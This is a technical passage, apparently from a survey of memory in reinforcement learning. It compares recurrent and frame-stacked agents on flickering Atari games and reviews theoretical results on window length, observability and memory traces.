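The ten-frame network also has to learn more from the same experience. Each of its first-layer filters has 640 weights, 64 for each slot, so training the weights that recognize the ball in one slot doesn't train those for the other nine. DRQN's filters have 64 weights each and process every frame in the same way, and the LSTM applies the same update rule at every step. When a frame is blank, the LSTM can keep its stored values largely unchanged.

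This explanation follows from the architecture, and Hausknecht and Stone did not test it. One test would be to give a feedforward network the last few visible frames and the age of each. If its score rose to DRQN's level, the main obstacle would be that information shifts between slots.

Other studies have also found that agents can play poorly even when they are given enough information. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), agents with a 32-frame stack did no better than memoryless ones, although the stack contained what they needed. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a hand-written rule to confirm that the frame-stacked agent's input was sufficient for one of the paper's tasks.

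### Ten flickering games and nine ordinary ones

Hausknecht and Stone also trained both kinds of agent on nine other games, with and without flicker, and found that Pong was unusual. The table gives the agents' average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Game | DRQN, ordinary | DQN, ordinary | DRQN, flickering | DQN, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,020 (312) | 1,070 (345) | 1,032 (410) | 1,010 (535) |
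| Beam Rider | 3,269 (1,167) | 6,923 (1,027) | 618 (115) | 1,685.6 (875) |
| Bowling | 62 (5.9) | 72 (11) | 65.5 (13) | 57.3 (8) |
| Centipede | 3,534 (1,601) | 3,653 (1,903) | 4,319.2 (4,378) | 5,268.1 (2,052) |
| Chopper Command | 2,070 (875) | 1,460 (976) | 1,330 (294) | 1,450 (787.8) |
| Double Dunk | −2 (7.8) | −10 (3.5) | −14 (2.5) | −16.2 (2.6) |
| Frostbite | 2,875 (535) | 519 (363) | 414 (494) | 436 (462.5) |
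| Ice Hockey | −4.4 (1.6) | −3.5 (3.5) | −5.4 (2.7) | −4.2 (1.5) |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,048 (653) | 2,363 (735) | 1,739 (942) | 1,824 (490) |
| Pong | – | – | 12.1 (2.2) | −9.9 (3.3) |

With flicker, the only statistically significant differences were in Pong, where DRQN scored higher, and Beam Rider, where DQN did. Without flicker, the only significant differences were in Frostbite, where DRQN scored higher, and again Beam Rider, where DQN did. Hausknecht and Stone conclude that recurrence has no systematic advantage over stacking, and describe Pong as an outlier.

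The flickering games do not all test memory equally well. In Asteroids, blanking half the frames made almost no difference to either agent. In Centipede, both agents scored higher on average with flicker, although the scores varied so much that this may be due to chance. If an agent scores as well with half its observations blanked, either the game does not require much memory at that level of play or the agent was not using the missing detail. Either way, the similar scores of DRQN and DQN in these games are weak evidence that their memories are equally good.

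Flicker cut DRQN's score in Beam Rider by 81% and DQN's by 76%. But DQN had already scored about twice as much as DRQN without flicker, so most of its advantage under flicker did not come from the blank frames. Hausknecht and Stone had used Beam Rider to choose DRQN's architecture, so poor tuning for the game is unlikely to explain DRQN's lower scores.

Frostbite shows the opposite pattern, with DRQN losing its advantage when the screen flickered. The player jumps between rows of drifting ice to build an igloo, then enters it to reach the next level. After about 12,000 episodes on the ordinary version, DRQN's score rose sharply as it learned to complete the first level reliably. The improvement might reflect better memory of how the ice was moving, but an agent can also find such a strategy by luck during exploration.

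Hausknecht and Stone expected DRQN to have no advantage in the ordinary games because they considered all nine fully observable from four frames. But Castro argues that stacking frames is only a way to cope with partial observability and is not guaranteed to eliminate it. The scores are not enough to determine whether four frames made the games fully observable, because a difference in scores could come from either memory or learning.

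The comparison has three further weaknesses. The average scores come from only ten episodes per evaluation, which is enough for Pong, where the 22-point gap is many times larger than the variation between episodes, but not for Centipede. Hausknecht and Stone also report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would change if they retrained the networks from different starting weights. Finally, their version of DQN scored less than half as much as the original in Centipede and Chopper Command, which makes it a weak baseline in those two games.

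The ten-game table does not give DQN's stack length. If it was ten frames, the agents had roughly similar histories. If it was the usual four, the Pong result partly reflects missing information, and the results on the other games favour stacking more, because a short window would have matched an agent trained on ten-step sequences in almost every game. The three-way comparison on Pong avoids this ambiguity, so it is better evidence that a longer stack did not close the gap.

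### Adding a stack to the recurrent agent

If the stack is good at showing velocity and the LSTM at keeping information for longer, an agent with both might outperform an agent with only one. In the later revision, Hausknecht and Stone therefore gave DRQN the last four frames at every step and trained it over ten steps as before. Each training sequence covered 13 frames, because the first of its ten stacks included three earlier frames. The convolutional layers could now detect motion, which in theory left the LSTM free for more complex processing.

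The combination brought no gain on the games Hausknecht and Stone examined. They suggest that the network, the largest they tried, may have had too many weights and overfit its training experience. It was also the slowest to train, and a longer stack with longer sequences would make the training time prohibitive. They estimate that training with ten frames and 30 steps would take more than 56 days.

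The lack of a gain is easiest to explain in games where the current frame and a few older ones already show almost everything relevant, because the two memories then mostly duplicate each other. The result does not rule out a benefit in games with longer gaps between an event and the action that depends on it.

### When the blanking rate changes after training

Hausknecht and Stone took the best agents trained on flickering Pong and tested them with different proportions of blank frames, without further training. DRQN's score rose steadily as more frames became visible, and was nearly perfect when all were visible. The ten-frame DQN scored highest when slightly more frames were visible than in training, and its score fell as that proportion increased further.

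This may be because the frame-stacked agent rarely received a full stack during training. A ten-frame stack contained five visible frames on average, and all ten were visible in only 1 of 1,024 inputs. When the flicker stops, all ten are visible in every input. The first layer adds up contributions from all ten frames, so a stationary object can produce sums about twice as large as usual. DRQN also receives long runs of visible frames that were rare in training, but each update of its recurrent state resembles those in training, where half of the frames were visible.

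The declining score is further evidence that missing frames were not the ten-frame agent's only problem. It had learned to play with a particular mixture of visible and blank frames, and its policy did not transfer well to other mixtures. But this difference in robustness does not show that DRQN can remember events for longer.

Hausknecht and Stone also did the reverse, training agents on the nine ordinary games and then testing them with flicker. Both kinds of agent did much worse, but DRQN kept a larger share of its original score at every blanking rate. They averaged these percentages over all nine games, including Double Dunk and Ice Hockey, where negative original scores make the percentages hard to interpret. They also selected the highest-scoring policies for the test. The direction of the result still makes sense, because a blank frame enters DRQN's input only once and the LSTM can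 then process normal frames again, while the blank frame stays in a stacked input for as many steps as the stack has frames.

### Inside the two networks

In the symposium paper, Hausknecht and Stone searched for the game screens that most strongly activated individual units in the networks trained on flickering Pong. Most first-layer filters in the ten-frame DQN responded only to the paddle. Second-layer filters began to respond to the ball moving in particular directions, and nearly all third-layer filters responded to combinations of ball and paddle, including deflections. The network had evidently learned something about motion from the stacked frames, even though it scored poorly.

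"Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs" also shows game images that strongly activated three of DRQN's LSTM units. One unit responded most strongly when the agent missed the ball, one when the ball bounced off a paddle and one when it bounced off a wall. A bounce happens over several frames, and DRQN received only one frame per step, so the two bounce units suggest that the LSTM combined information across steps. The unit that responded to misses is weaker evidence because a single frame can show the ball behind the paddle. The images don't show whether any of these units influenced the agent's actions.

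A second analysis measured how blank frames change the activations. Hausknecht and Stone let DRQN play ten games of flickering Pong and recorded the LSTM's activations at each step. They then ran the network over the same ten games with every frame visible and recorded them again. If the network can infer what is happening behind a blank screen, the two sets of activations should be similar. The distance between two lists of activations u and v, with n units each, is

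E(u, v) = ‖u − v‖² / (2n)

For DQN they used the fully connected layer, which also has 512 units. The distances were much smaller for DRQN, but the raw numbers are not comparable. An LSTM unit's output lies between −1 and 1, while the output of a unit in DQN's layer has no upper limit. Hausknecht and Stone therefore divided by a second distance, which measures how far the activations have moved since the last visible frame. After i blank frames in a row, this gives

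loss ratio = average of E(all frames visible, with flicker) / E(with flicker now, with flicker i steps ago)

A ratio of zero would mean that the blanks made no difference. If the network froze its activations at the last visible frame, the denominator would be zero and the ratio would become very large. A low ratio therefore requires the activations to keep changing as they would if the screen were visible.

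DRQN had a lower ratio than the ten-frame DQN no matter how many consecutive frames were blank. But its activations were about equally far from those for the unobstructed game and those at the last visible frame. Hausknecht and Stone conclude that DRQN neither fully infers the game's hidden state nor fully preserves its earlier activations.

Part of DQN's result follows from how a stack works. After ten blank frames in a row, its input is empty, so its activations are the same whatever happened before. After three, the stack still holds seven older frames, and at least the most recent of these is visible. DQN's higher ratio at these shorter gaps suggests that it used the remaining information less effectively. The analysis counts all 512 units equally, including any that have little effect on the choice of action, so it cannot show how much of DRQN's higher score came from this difference.

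### Did both agents have the same history?

The comparison between DRQN and the ten-frame DQN is only approximately fair. Hausknecht and Stone consider it fair because training covers ten frames in both cases, but DRQN starts each training sequence with an empty hidden state, so its first output depends on one frame, its second on two, and only its last on all ten. Training adjusts the network at each of these steps, so the average history is 5.5 frames long. Averaged over histories of one to ten frames, the chance that at least two frames are visible is 70%, which is close to the four-frame stack's 69% and far below the ten-frame stack's 98.9%.

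DRQN thus had less information than the ten-frame agent for much of its training, which makes its better score on Pong more striking. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) explain in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* that later recurrent agents often avoid such short histories with a "burn-in". The network first processes some earlier observations to build up its hidden state, and is then trained only on the steps that follow. If the burn-in is too short, the network learns from hidden states that are not typical of play. Another method stores the hidden state from the original game, but this state becomes outdated as the network's weights change.

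During play, DRQN may have used more history than the stack, because its LSTM isn't limited to the last ten frames. Hausknecht and Stone note in a footnote that LSTMs trained on short sequences can generalize to longer ones. Their plot of DRQN's activations includes 12 blank frames in a row, three more than a ten-frame stack can bridge.

But memory of more than ten frames can hardly explain the Pong result. If only the ball's position and velocity matter, a ten-frame stack already contains enough information for about 99 of 100 decisions. Even perfect memory of earlier frames would directly help with only the remaining one. One could measure the contribution of this longer memory by clearing DRQN's hidden state before every action and rebuilding it from the last ten frames. Hausknecht and Stone do not report such a test.

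The amount of training also differed. DRQN learned from sequences with a target value for each step, while each DQN example has only one, so an equal number of training iterations does not necessarily mean an equal amount of learning. Because of this and the LSTM's additional weights, the difference in Pong scores cannot be attributed to the type of memory alone.

### Later flickering-screen studies

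Flickering Atari became a common test for agents with learned memory. In *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017) added the agent's previous action to DRQN's input. This helps when the screen is blank, because an agent that knows it has just moved the paddle up can update its estimate of where the paddle is. Zhu and colleagues argue for supplying the action explicitly because a network with a fixed policy would need the full history to reconstruct its own actions from the observations, and training uses only short pieces of that history.

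Their agent, ADRQN, first expands the action into a list of 512 numbers, because appending an 18-number code to the 3,136 image features had not worked well. They tested each trained agent in 50 games. On flickering Frostbite, ADRQN scored 2,002.5 and DRQN 673.5. On flickering Pong, ADRQN scored 7 and DRQN 1.6, whereas DRQN had scored 12.1 in Hausknecht and Stone's experiment. Both experiments used the same basic architecture, blanking rate and ten-step training, so DRQN's Pong score evidently depends on details of implementation or on chance in training. If 1.6 is the more typical result, about half of DRQN's lead over DQN on Pong disappears.

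Zhu and colleagues also repeated the tests with changed blanking rates, using only recurrent agents. After training with flicker, all three of their agents played Pong better as more frames became visible, which supports Hausknecht and Stone's finding for DRQN. After training without flicker, all three agents' scores dropped sharply when blank frames appeared. Recurrence alone therefore gives limited protection against a kind of disturbance absent from training.

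In *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) compared a plain recurrent agent with DVRL, an agent that maintains 15 weighted guesses about the game's hidden state. The plain agent used a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Both agents received one frame and the previous action, and learned with the A2C algorithm instead of Q-learning. The researchers trained each agent five times per game and used both the ordinary deterministic games and a version with sticky actions.

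In *Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations*, Ma, Karkus and colleagues (2020) later tested a related agent, DPFRL, three times per game. DPFRL also maintains a set of weighted guesses but does not have to learn to predict whole images. The table compares the flickering Pong scores from these studies.

| Study | Agent | Sticky actions | Score on flickering Pong |
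|---|---|---|---|
| Hausknecht and Stone | DQN (stack length not given) | no | −9.9 |
| Hausknecht and Stone | DRQN | no | 12.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | DRQN, trained again | no | 1.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ADRQN | no | 7 |
| Igl and colleagues | GRU | no | 19.3 |
| Igl and colleagues | GRU | yes | 6.33 |
| Igl and colleagues | DVRL | no | 20.07 |
| Igl and colleagues | DVRL | yes | 18.17 |
| Ma and colleagues | DPFRL | yes | 15.40 |

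Igl and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with those of DRQN and ADRQN because the learning algorithms differ. Even excluding DVRL, recurrent agents that receive one frame at a time score between 1.6 and 19.3 without sticky actions. This spread of almost 18 points is not much smaller than the 22-point gap between DRQN and DQN in 2015. If the learning algorithm and other details matter this much for recurrent agents, a frame-stacked agent with better training might also score far higher than DQN's −9.9.

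The length of the training sequences also matters. On flickering Chopper Command, Igl and colleagues varied how many steps back the training signal could travel. Both of their agents did better with a higher limit, and very low limits hurt the GRU agent more than DVRL. They used a limit of 50 steps in their main experiments, while Hausknecht and Stone used ten, so DRQN's results may understate how well a recurrent network can handle blank frames.

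Ma and colleagues also placed random videos behind the flickering games. Blank frames were as frequent as before, so the agents needed about as much memory, but the relevant objects were harder to find. On Pong, DVRL fell from 18.17 to −19.78 and the GRU agent from 6.33 to 2.62, while DPFRL remained at about 15. DVRL has to model the whole image, including the irrelevant video, which probably explains its drop. A poor score on a flickering game can therefore result from a failure of perception, even in an agent that previously coped well with blank frames.

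*ESCORT* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent results on blanked Atari screens. Its agent, which also tracks several possible states at once, performed about as well as DVRL in Pong and Ice Hockey and better in Ms. Pacman and Asteroids, where it has to follow several ghosts or rocks. Like the other studies since 2015, this one compares agents with learned memory and does not include a frame-stacked agent on the flickering games. Hausknecht and Stone's experiments therefore remain the main direct comparison between a frame stack and a recurrent network under flicker.

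Clark and colleagues later tested recurrence on ordinary Atari games by adding a component called RISE to Beyond the Rainbow, a strong non-recurrent descendant of DQN. RISE passes each observation through a fixed image encoder once and stores the result, so an LSTM can process the last 160 encodings without repeating the computationally intensive image processing. This raised the average for the middle half of the results, measured relative to human scores, by 35.6%, though the improvement varied greatly between games.

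The gain may not come from memory alone, because RISE also adds new image features and more weights. The standard version uses an encoder trained on photographs. Shrinking the images instead also improved the scores, but by less. Clark and colleagues also tried adding either RISE or an ordinary LSTM to Rainbow, an older non-recurrent agent, but neither improved its performance.

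## When a fixed window is enough, and what a longer one costs

In flickering Pong, a ten-frame stack nearly always contained enough to work out the ball's velocity, yet the agent played poorly. An agent can have the information it needs and still fail to learn from it. Theoretical work on windows addresses both issues by studying how many recent steps, *m*, an environment requires and how much more data an agent needs as *m* grows. The environment determines *m*, while the designer chooses the window length, *k*. A window is long enough if *k* is at least *m*.

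### Exact conditions

An environment is Markov of order *m* if the last *m* frames, with the actions taken since the first of them, predict what comes next as well as the whole history would:

P(what comes next | last m frames and the actions since) = P(what comes next | whole history)

For *m* = 1, this is the ordinary Markov property. An agent that receives those frames and actions can do as well as one that remembers everything.

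Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, define a closely related condition, which they chose partly because frame stacking is so common. An environment is *m*-step decodable if some fixed rule, which the agent need not know, recovers the hidden state from the last *m* frames and the *m* − 1 actions between them. Their example is a robot working out its velocity from its last few camera images. In such an environment, some policy that uses only the last *m* steps is as good as any that uses the whole history.

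A decodable environment is also Markov of order *m*, because the past affects the future only through the state, and the window determines the state. But an environment can be Markov of order *m* without being decodable. For example, a game might redraw its hidden state at random at every step and show it through noise. No window determines the state, but older frames contain no information about it, so one frame is enough.

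The decoding rule has to work only for sequences that can occur, so a shorter window is sometimes enough. In the earlier bounce example, the agent needed a third frame because the ball seemed to be at rest in the last two. If every ball in the game moves at two columns per step, no ball is ever at rest, and two frames are enough to conclude that this one has bounced.

Lin's gift-packing robot fails the condition for every *m*, because it can wait in front of the closed box until nothing in its window shows whether the gift is inside.

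Decodability can be stricter than an agent needs, because it must hold for every possible sequence of actions. In a T-maze with a corridor of length N, a window of N + 1 frames is enough for an agent that walks straight to the junction. But if the agent lingers, the sign can drop out of the window, so the maze is not (N + 1)-step decodable. The guarantee also assumes that the window includes past actions. The standard Atari stack omits them, so the guarantee covers that stack only where the frames reveal enough about what the agent did.

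### Approximate conditions: old information that fades

Now suppose a sensor reports the true state half the time and a randomly chosen state otherwise. It can be wrong any number of times in a row, so no window identifies the state with certainty. But an agent with many readings can be nearly sure of the state, and the oldest readings make little difference.

The agent's belief makes this precise. It is the list of probabilities of each hidden state, given the whole history, and an optimal policy needs nothing else. After action a and observation y, Bayes' rule gives the new belief, where ∝ means "proportional to" and the sum runs over all previous states x′:

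new b(x) ∝ P(y | x) × Σ P(x | x′, a) b(x′)

An agent with a window does not know what the belief was when the window began. It can assume that all states were equally likely then, and apply the rule to the observations and actions in the window. Whether the window is long enough depends on how quickly the error from this assumption fades. Researchers call this fading filter stability, and *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) directly relates it to the reward lost by using a finite window.

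Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove that the effect wears off quickly if the observations are informative enough. They call an environment γ-observable if, for any two beliefs,

distance between the predicted observations ≥ γ × distance between the beliefs

Here the distance between two lists of probabilities is the sum of their absolute differences. With two states, the sensor above is right 75% of the time, because a random report is right half the time. The beliefs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.8 apart. The first gives the two possible readings probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and the second gives them (0.5, 0.5), which are 0.4 apart. The distance halves in the same way for any other pair of beliefs, so γ = 1/2.

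A false belief predicts different observations from the true one, so observations can correct it. On average, an observation reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs by exactly the divergence between their predictions for that observation. A γ above zero ensures some average reduction whenever the beliefs differ, but a single misleading observation can still push them further apart.

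From this, with further work, Golowich and colleagues derive a window length. The expected distance between the window's belief and the true one is at most ε once the window covers *t* steps, where

t ≥ C γ^(−4) log(S / ε)

S is the number of hidden states and C is a constant. A second proof gives C γ^(−2) log(S / ε) log(log(S) / ε), which is better when the observations are only slightly informative. Both windows grow slowly with the size of the environment and the required accuracy. Neither proof requires assumptions about how the state changes.

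The theorem shows how the required window length grows, but its constants are too large for choosing *k* in practice. With two states, γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the second proof requires about 1.5 million steps. Yet if the state never changes, 20 readings from the sensor, 15 of them right, already give odds of 59,049 to 1 (3^10) in favour of the true state.

A more useful number comes from a modified version of the flickering games in which each visible frame shows the game's full state and half the frames are blank. This game also has γ = 1/2. One visible frame anywhere in the window identifies the state at that moment, and the update rule carries the belief forward from there, so the window's belief is wrong only if every frame in it is blank. The chance of that is 1/2^k, so seven frames are enough to keep it below 1%.

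Real Pong fails this condition, with or without flicker. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so two completely different beliefs can predict the same observation, and γ is zero. Without flicker, a few frames reveal the velocity, so decodability covers the velocity problem. The noisy sensor, by contrast, is observable but not decodable. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a version of observability that spans several steps would give similar guarantees.

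In the T-maze corridor, too, γ is zero, because the frames are the same wherever the goal is. Once the sign has left the window, the belief based on the window is 50:50, while the belief based on the full history is certain, and walking further doesn't reduce the difference. Observability also fails in any environment with fewer possible observations than states.

Golowich and colleagues show that planning becomes hard again if the condition requires only that each pair of states produce observations with different probabilities. For example, three states might produce a red light with probability 0, 1/2 and 1. An agent that is certain of the middle state and an agent that considers the two outer states equally likely both predict a red light with probability 1/2, so observing the light cannot show which agent is right.

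Early observations can also become obsolete because the state itself changes at random. Earlier guarantees required this kind of mixing under every action. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) weakens the conditions and still finds that the error falls exponentially with the window's length. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) assumes that the beliefs from any two histories move closer together at every step. According to the paper, guarantees for finite windows seem "hopeless" without some such forgetting, since important information could lie arbitrarily far in the past.

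### The number of windows

With |Y| possible observations, there are |Y|^m possible windows of length *m*. Four observations and a window of ten give 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible windows. If the agent also has two actions and the window includes the nine actions between the frames, the number rises to about 537 million.

An agent that stores a separate entry for each window has to learn about each one separately. Efroni and colleagues analyse this approach, treating every window as one "megastate" and applying an ordinary algorithm for fully observed tasks. Their bound on the number of samples needed is proportional to |Y|^m A^m, where A is the number of actions. The running time of Golowich and colleagues' planning method grows similarly, even though the method is given the environment's rules in advance. It is roughly (|Y| × A) raised to the power of the window length. That is still a large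 improvement on planning in arbitrary POMDPs, where a policy may have to distinguish every possible history of the whole episode.

The count is meaningless for images, because an agent will hardly ever receive the same stack twice. It has to generalize from some windows to others. The velocity filter described earlier does this by applying the same rule wherever the ball is.

Efroni and colleagues prove that, with generalization, the bound need not depend on the number of observations. Their algorithm, m-GOLF, starts with a set of candidate functions that each predict future reward from a window and an action. It picks the candidate that predicts the most reward from the start of the episode and follows it. To test the predictions for a given step, the algorithm stops following the candidate shortly before that step and takes *m* random actions. It then discards candidates whose predictions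 do not fit the rewards and the predictions one step later.

The number of samples grows with A^m, the number of hidden states and the logarithm of the number of candidates, so multiplying the number of candidates by a million adds only about 14 to the last factor. The proof requires that the set contain the correct function and that a second set be rich enough to express the one-step update of every candidate. The result shows that a large number of possible windows is not an obstacle in itself, though it applies to m-GOLF and not to DQN.

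The number of possible windows, |Y|^m, matters again when the windows have nothing in common. Suppose each window has a good and a bad action, and no pattern links one window to another. A set of candidates that covers every possibility then needs 2^(|Y|^m) members, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to |Y|^m. No network can generalize in such a task, because what it learns about one window is useless for the others.

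A good network does not remove the factor A^m either. Efroni and colleagues prove that some *m*-step decodable environments require a number of samples proportional to A^m. The problem is like opening a combination lock when only one sequence of *m* actions works and wrong attempts give no hint. The agent has to try sequences until it finds the right one. With the 18 actions of the Atari controller, there are 104,976 sequences of length four and about 3.6 trillion of length ten. Games that reward partial progress are much easier, so these counts describe the worst case. It is an open question whether an agent that learns with a table can avoid the factor |Y|^m, and Efroni and colleagues conjecture that it can.

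Many agents train in simulators, which can reveal the hidden state to the learning algorithm. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) shows that with this information, the data needed in decodable environments grows only polynomially, even if the designer does not know *m*. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examines a common method that first trains an expert with access to the state, then trains a second policy to imitate the expert from observations alone.

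Lengthening a window often stops helping before it becomes impossible. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, agents with a 60-frame window, which covered the whole episode, got the same results as agents with a 20-frame window. On one task, agents with a single frame performed equally well.

### Memory traces

Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, propose a memory that does not grow with the length of history it covers. Instead of storing past observations separately, the agent keeps a running average:

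z_t = λ z_(t−1) + (1 − λ) y_t

Here y_t is the current observation, written as a list with a 1 in the position of that observation and 0 everywhere else. The trace z_t therefore has |Y| numbers, however long the episode. The factor λ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, controls how slowly the trace forgets. At λ = 0 it contains only the current observation. Substituting the rule into itself shows the weight of each earlier observation:

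z_t = (1 − λ) (y_t + λ y_(t−1) + λ² y_(t−2) + …)

The rule has the same form as the frame buffer's, but it multiplies old observations by λ instead of shifting them to the next slot, so they fade gradually rather than dropping out.

Averaging can preserve the order of events. When λ = 0.1, each step contributes one decimal digit to the part of the trace that belongs to observation A. The digit is 9 if the agent observed A at that step and 0 otherwise. If the agent observed A now, something else one step ago and A two steps ago, the value is 0.909. Eberhard and colleagues prove that, for any fraction λ between 0 and 1, two different finite histories always have different traces, so in principle an agent could reconstruct the full history.

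The difficulty is precision, because in the decimal example an event ten steps old changes only the eleventh digit. A function that reacts to that event must change sharply in response to a tiny difference in its input, and neural networks learn gradual functions more easily. Eberhard and colleagues therefore cap the function's steepness at a number L, called the Lipschitz constant, and ask how much data an agent needs for a given L. They study how to predict the future reward of a fixed policy from recorded episodes, which is a simpler problem than learning to act.

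#### Below one half

If λ is below 1/2, traces and windows are equivalent in this analysis. For every window length there is an L at which functions of the trace predict at least as well as functions of the window, and the bound on the complexity of learning them grows at the same rate, |Y|^m. Conversely, for every L there is a window length that predicts almost as well as the trace, with comparable learning complexity.

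The boundary is one half because the newest observation has weight 1 − λ and all older ones together have weight λ. When λ is below one half, the newest observation outweighs the rest, so traces with different newest observations form separate groups. Each group splits in the same way by the second-newest observation, and so on back through the history. An agent can read off the observations one at a time, as with the decimal digits, but distinguishing all the windows takes as much data as before. When λ is above one half, the groups can overlap.

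#### Above one half

Slower forgetting blurs the distinctions between many histories, but it can make the important ones easier to tell apart. The T-maze is the main example. In the version that Eberhard and colleagues analyse, the maze has *k* tiles, including the start and the junction, so an agent at the junction needs a window of *k* frames to have the sign from the start in its input. At that point, the sign's weight in the trace is (1 − λ) λ^(k−1), which is largest when λ = (k − 1)/k.

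For a maze of ten tiles, the sign's remaining weight is largest at λ = 0.9, where it is 0.039. At λ = 0.4 it is 0.00016, about 250 times smaller. At λ = 0.99 it is 0.009, because the trace changes so slowly that the sign barely enters it.

With this choice of λ, the steepness the agent needs grows only in proportion to *k*. The maze has five possible observations, so the complexity of learning with a window is at least proportional to 5^k, while with traces it is at most proportional to k^4.

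| Tiles in the maze (k) | 5^k | k^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10,000 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 160,000 |

The table leaves out the constants, which favour the window. If predictions may be off by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the bound for traces becomes smaller than the bound for the window only at 21 tiles.

The comparison also counts every possible window, although very few occur in this maze. Because the agent walks straight to the junction, it can encounter only 2k + 2 different histories, which is 22 for ten tiles. A table with entries only for the windows encountered would need little data. Eberhard and colleagues acknowledge that a high complexity of this kind does not prove that learning will be hard. The result is more relevant to agents that have to learn without knowing which windows will occur, and that encounter many more of them because they wander.

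The T-maze also suits traces because the signs appear only at the start, so nothing else is added to their positions in the trace. If the same signs also appeared along the corridor as decoys, each decoy would have more weight than the original sign. The trace would still differ between the two goals, but a function that changes gradually with the trace would have trouble telling them apart.

Noisy observations are the other case that favours a high λ. Eberhard and colleagues consider a two-state environment where the state changes with probability p at each step and the observation is wrong with probability q. If observations are unreliable and the state seldom changes, the agent should average many observations, so λ should be above one half. If the state changes often, old observations are out of date and a low λ is better.

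### A noisy random walk and a longer T-maze

Eberhard and colleagues first tested traces on prediction, in a line of 1,001 states. The agent starts in the middle and jumps at random to one of the 100 states on either side. The reward is 1 for going over the right edge and −1 for going over the left, and either returns the agent to the middle. With probability 0.5 the agent observes which of 11 equal sections it is in, and otherwise it receives a random section number. With 11 observations for 1,001 states, this environment is not observable in the sense of Golowich and colleagues, so their guarantee does not apply.

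Eberhard and colleagues trained agents for 100,000 steps to predict future reward, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The trace agent had 11 weights, one for each section. The window agent had a separate weight for every possible window, which makes 11^m weights for a window of m observations. A window of four has 14,641 weights, and a window of five has 161,051, more than the number of training steps. The trace agent made much smaller errors. The window agent could have performed well in theory, but it had too little experience to learn all its weights.

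A third agent joined the last *m* observations into one list, as frame stacking does, and had only 11 × m weights. It could have imitated a trace closely by giving older observations smaller weights, or used other weights instead, but it did no better than the trace agent. The comparison did not put windows at a disadvantage, since Eberhard and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each window length but used a single rate for all traces.

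The other experiment tested control. In a grid version of the T-maze, the agent sees a coloured tile at the start and must choose the end tile of the same colour. The agents used a small network with two layers of 64 units and learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. One agent had a frame stack exactly as long as the corridor. Another had two traces, one with λ = 0 for the current observation and one with λ = (k − 1)/k for the past. Each agent trained for about a billion steps, with 50 repetitions.

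In long corridors, the agent with two traces succeeded more often than the frame-stacked agent, although the stack always contained the starting colour. Eberhard and colleagues attribute this to the size of the network's input, which grows with the window under frame stacking but stays fixed with traces. The frame-stacked network has to learn that only one of its many slots matters. It does not need a separate entry for each window, so it avoids the combinatorial explosion of the random walk.

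The designers used the known length of the corridor to set the stack's length and the trace's λ, so both agents had help that would not be available in an unfamiliar task. The experiment also doesn't compare traces with an LSTM, so it is evidence against very long stacks but not against learned memory. It remains unclear how well traces would work when objects move across a detailed image, because neither experiment used Atari screens.

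### From traces to beliefs

A trace averages observations regardless of what they imply about the state. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) studies a related memory that stores evidence for each hidden state. At every step, it moves each state's evidence to the state that should follow and adds the evidence from the new observation. For example, evidence that a ball is in column 4 and moving right at two columns per step becomes evidence that it is in column 6 with the same velocity.

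If the state changes in a fully predictable way, this memory can reproduce the exact belief based on the whole history, even though its update is linear and its size is only the number of hidden states. No finite window can do this in general, because old observations never become obsolete. If the state occasionally departs from its predictable course, with a probability proportional to a small number ε, the memory has to forget slowly. Its long-run probability of picking the wrong state is then on the order of ε log(1/ε), the same rate as the best possible method. Zhao and colleagues find that forgetting should be slower in more predictable environments, much as a state that seldom changes needs a high λ in the two-state example.

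## Events older than the window

Unlike a memory trace, a frame stack drops old observations all at once, and the T-maze shows what this costs.

Suppose the sign has already left the stack when the agent reaches the junction. The stack then contains the same frames whichever sign the agent saw, so a feedforward policy must turn north with the same probability, p, in both cases. If the two goals are equally likely, the chance of a correct turn is

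½ p + ½ (1 − p) = ½

Because p cancels out, neither more training nor a larger network can help.

*Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a corridor of length 3, where length is the number of cells between the sign and the junction. The walk therefore takes four steps and produces five frames. The table shows a four-frame stack, with the oldest frame first and dashes for empty slots.

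| Position | Stack after a green sign | Stack after a red sign |
|---|---|---|
| Start | –, –, –, green | –, –, –, red |
| First corridor cell | –, –, green, grey | –, –, red, grey |
| Second corridor cell | –, green, grey, grey | –, red, grey, grey |
| Third corridor cell | green, grey, grey, grey | red, grey, grey, grey |
| Junction | grey, grey, grey, blue | grey, grey, grey, blue |

The sign drops out of the window on the step when the agent needs it. A fifth slot would be enough for an agent that walks straight to the junction, but not for one that lingers. In one version of the task, the maze moves the agent forward at every step whatever it does, so the required window length is fixed. In the other, the agent moves freely and must first find the sign, which is one cell behind its starting point, so no finite window is enough for every path.

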